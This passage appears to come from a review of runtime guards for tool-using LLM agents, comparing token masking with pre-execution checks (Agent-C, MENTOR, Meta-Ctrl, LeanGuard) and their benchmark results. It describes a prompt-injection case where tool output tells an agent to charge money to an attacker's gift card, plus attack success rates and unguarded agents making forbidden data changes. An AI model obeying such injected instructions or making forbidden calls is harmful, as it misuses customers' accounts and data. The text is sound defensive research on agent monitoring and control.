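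The token shield returns the same written advice after each call, so missing advice can't explain its lower scores. The boosts may have pushed the model to make calls at the wrong time. The sampling settings also differed. For the token shield, Anand and colleagues turned off a filter that normally removes the least likely tokens, because it could remove tokens the shield needs. They also warn that the token shield relies on each model's exact format for tool calls and can harm performance if the format does not match.

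MENTOR does not strictly enforce duties either. On MANTRA, the agent may make 40 calls, but after 25 the shield lets it finish even if it has not fulfilled all its duties. MENTOR also cannot control what the agent writes to people, so Anand and colleagues consider it unsuitable for conversational tasks.

### Plans for robots

Meta-Ctrl, the household-robot planner, applies its rules while the model writes the entire plan, before the robot acts. Yidou-Weng and colleagues treat each complete action, such as `OPEN(dishwasher)`, as one symbol, which they call a meta-token. A finite automaton reads these symbols and tracks the goal and the state of the room, including what the robot is holding and whether the dishwasher is open.

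The model writes tokens, but the rules apply to actions, so Meta-Ctrl has to connect the two. For each action that the text so far could become, it multiplies the estimated probability of that action by the estimated probability that a plan continuing with it will satisfy the rules. It then adds up the products. If the dishwasher is closed, no valid plan continues with putting a plate into it. A token that leads only to that action therefore gets a probability of zero, and the model has to choose another action, such as opening the door. The calculation requires every sequence of actions to have exactly one tokenisation, so the grammar permits only the canonical one.

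On 100 household tasks, 1% of Llama 3.1 8B's plans were executable, with or without Ctrl-G's format constraint. When Ctrl-G enforced the rules about actions, every plan ran to the end and 47% completed the task. An older prompting method often failed on conditions that the automaton tracks. Sixty of its 100 plans failed when the robot tried to pick something up, for example because its hands were already full.

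Other tests show that an executable plan can still fail to achieve its goal. On BEHAVIOR, a set of simulated household activities, Meta-Ctrl raised the share of a 20-billion-parameter model's plans that were executable from 51% to 90%, but the share that achieved the goal stayed at 40%.

Meta-Ctrl depends on knowing in advance what each action will do. A robot can usually assume that opening a dishwasher will work, but a customer-service agent cannot know whether a login will succeed until it tries. If Meta-Ctrl can prove that no plan satisfies the rules about actions, it drops those rules and enforces only the format. Stopping would be safer for an agent whose actions have real consequences.

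### Checking only before execution

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents LeanGuard, a system that checks each complete tool call just before the tool runs and doesn't change the model's token probabilities. The rules are programs in Lean, a language that can also express and check mathematical proofs. Because the rules refer to the present and the past, such as whether the agent has ever read the order in question, LeanGuard can evaluate them directly on the recorded history.

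LeanGuard lets a call run only if a rule permits it, the call meets every requirement and no prohibition applies. It also blocks the call if data is missing or malformed. Sankar and colleagues prove that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the formal meaning of the rules. This proof rules out forbidden changes by the agent only if LeanGuard has accurate facts about the database and every call that matters passes through it.

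LeanGuard gets the customer's consent from outside the model, through a trusted screen. Each confirmation is valid once, for the exact call the customer confirmed. The agent can't produce a confirmation by calling a tool, whereas it can with Agent-C's `action_confirmed`. In the paper's main example, a tool's output contains an injected instruction to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the customer has not confirmed it and the card isn't on the customer's account.

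The main test used τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules, covering the parts of the benchmark's policies that a program can check on tool calls. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The largest of the five models also judged whether the agents, itself included, had broken the original English rules:

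| Result (%) | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Episodes the judge flagged | 9.7 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

Unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data. Agents with LeanGuard made none, but the judge still flagged about 6% of their episodes. Some of these flags may be the judge's mistakes, and others may involve English rules without a formal counterpart. This gap is a reason for caution about Agent-C's 100%, because no judge compared its traces with the English text.

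On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also cut the completion rate of harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents in this test had permission to read data but not to change it, so harmless tasks that required a change also failed. In the telecom domain, where harmless tasks required no changes, their completion rate stayed the same.

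LeanGuard can also search for a small edit that would make a blocked call permissible, and prove that the rules allow the edited call. If an account has spent 60 of its 100-unit budget, the search can reduce a proposed payment of 70 to 40. The search repaired 88 of 252 recorded calls that LeanGuard had blocked because of an argument's value, typically in 2 milliseconds. The running system does not use these repairs yet.

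### Masking or checking at execution

The systems differ in when they apply their rules and what they do if a call fails:

| System | Rules about earlier steps apply to | Works with closed models | When nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Finished calls, with retries | Yes, by resampling | Harmless error call |
| MENTOR | Tokens, then finished calls | Yes, with text feedback | Blocks the call and suggests another |
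| Meta-Ctrl | Tokens of the whole plan | No | Enforces only the format |
| LeanGuard | Finished calls | Yes | Denial, optionally with a hint |

For an agent that calls tools one at a time, the mask adds little to the guarantee. Agent-C, MENTOR and LeanGuard all get their protection from checking the finished call. A mask could replace that check if a program rebuilt an exact grammar before every call, but the facts may change while the model is writing. For example, a warehouse may ship an order while the agent writes the call to cancel it. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the data, while LeanGuard ties each confirmation to a numbered version of the data. Checking just before the call runs leaves less time for changes. Relying on checks of finished calls also matches the result on guards and monitors, which says that a monitor can be exact whenever a program can recognise the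 forbidden sequences of actions.

Masks can improve task success more than the alternatives, but the evidence is mixed. With one small model, Agent-C scored 2.5 to 5.6 points higher when it backtracked than when it resampled whole calls. MENTOR's token shield helped Llama on one benchmark but did worse than text on the other. Good feedback may have much the same effect. LeanGuard's hints led to higher task success than a bare denial for four of the five Qwen models, but the largest model's success fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Nobody has compared all of these systems on the same tasks.

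Masking also requires more access and maintenance than a check before execution. It needs the model's next-token probabilities, and MENTOR's token shield needs a new implementation for each tool-call format. A check before execution works with any model, even if the developer switches models later. It therefore makes sense to build the check first and add a mask if the agent wastes too many attempts on blocked calls.

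Neither approach can make up for bad rules. When Claude Sonnet replaced Claude Opus 5 as the translator of MENTOR's manuals, the share of operations tasks that a Qwen3 agent completed in all three runs fell from 64% to 34%. Overly strict rules lower figures like these because they stop the agent from finishing its work, but overly loose ones, like Claude's rule for reading customer details, may not affect any score until somebody tries to exploit them. Developers therefore need test cases in which a customer asks for someone else's data or names a stranger's gift card, and a person has to use the English rules to decide the right outcome for each.
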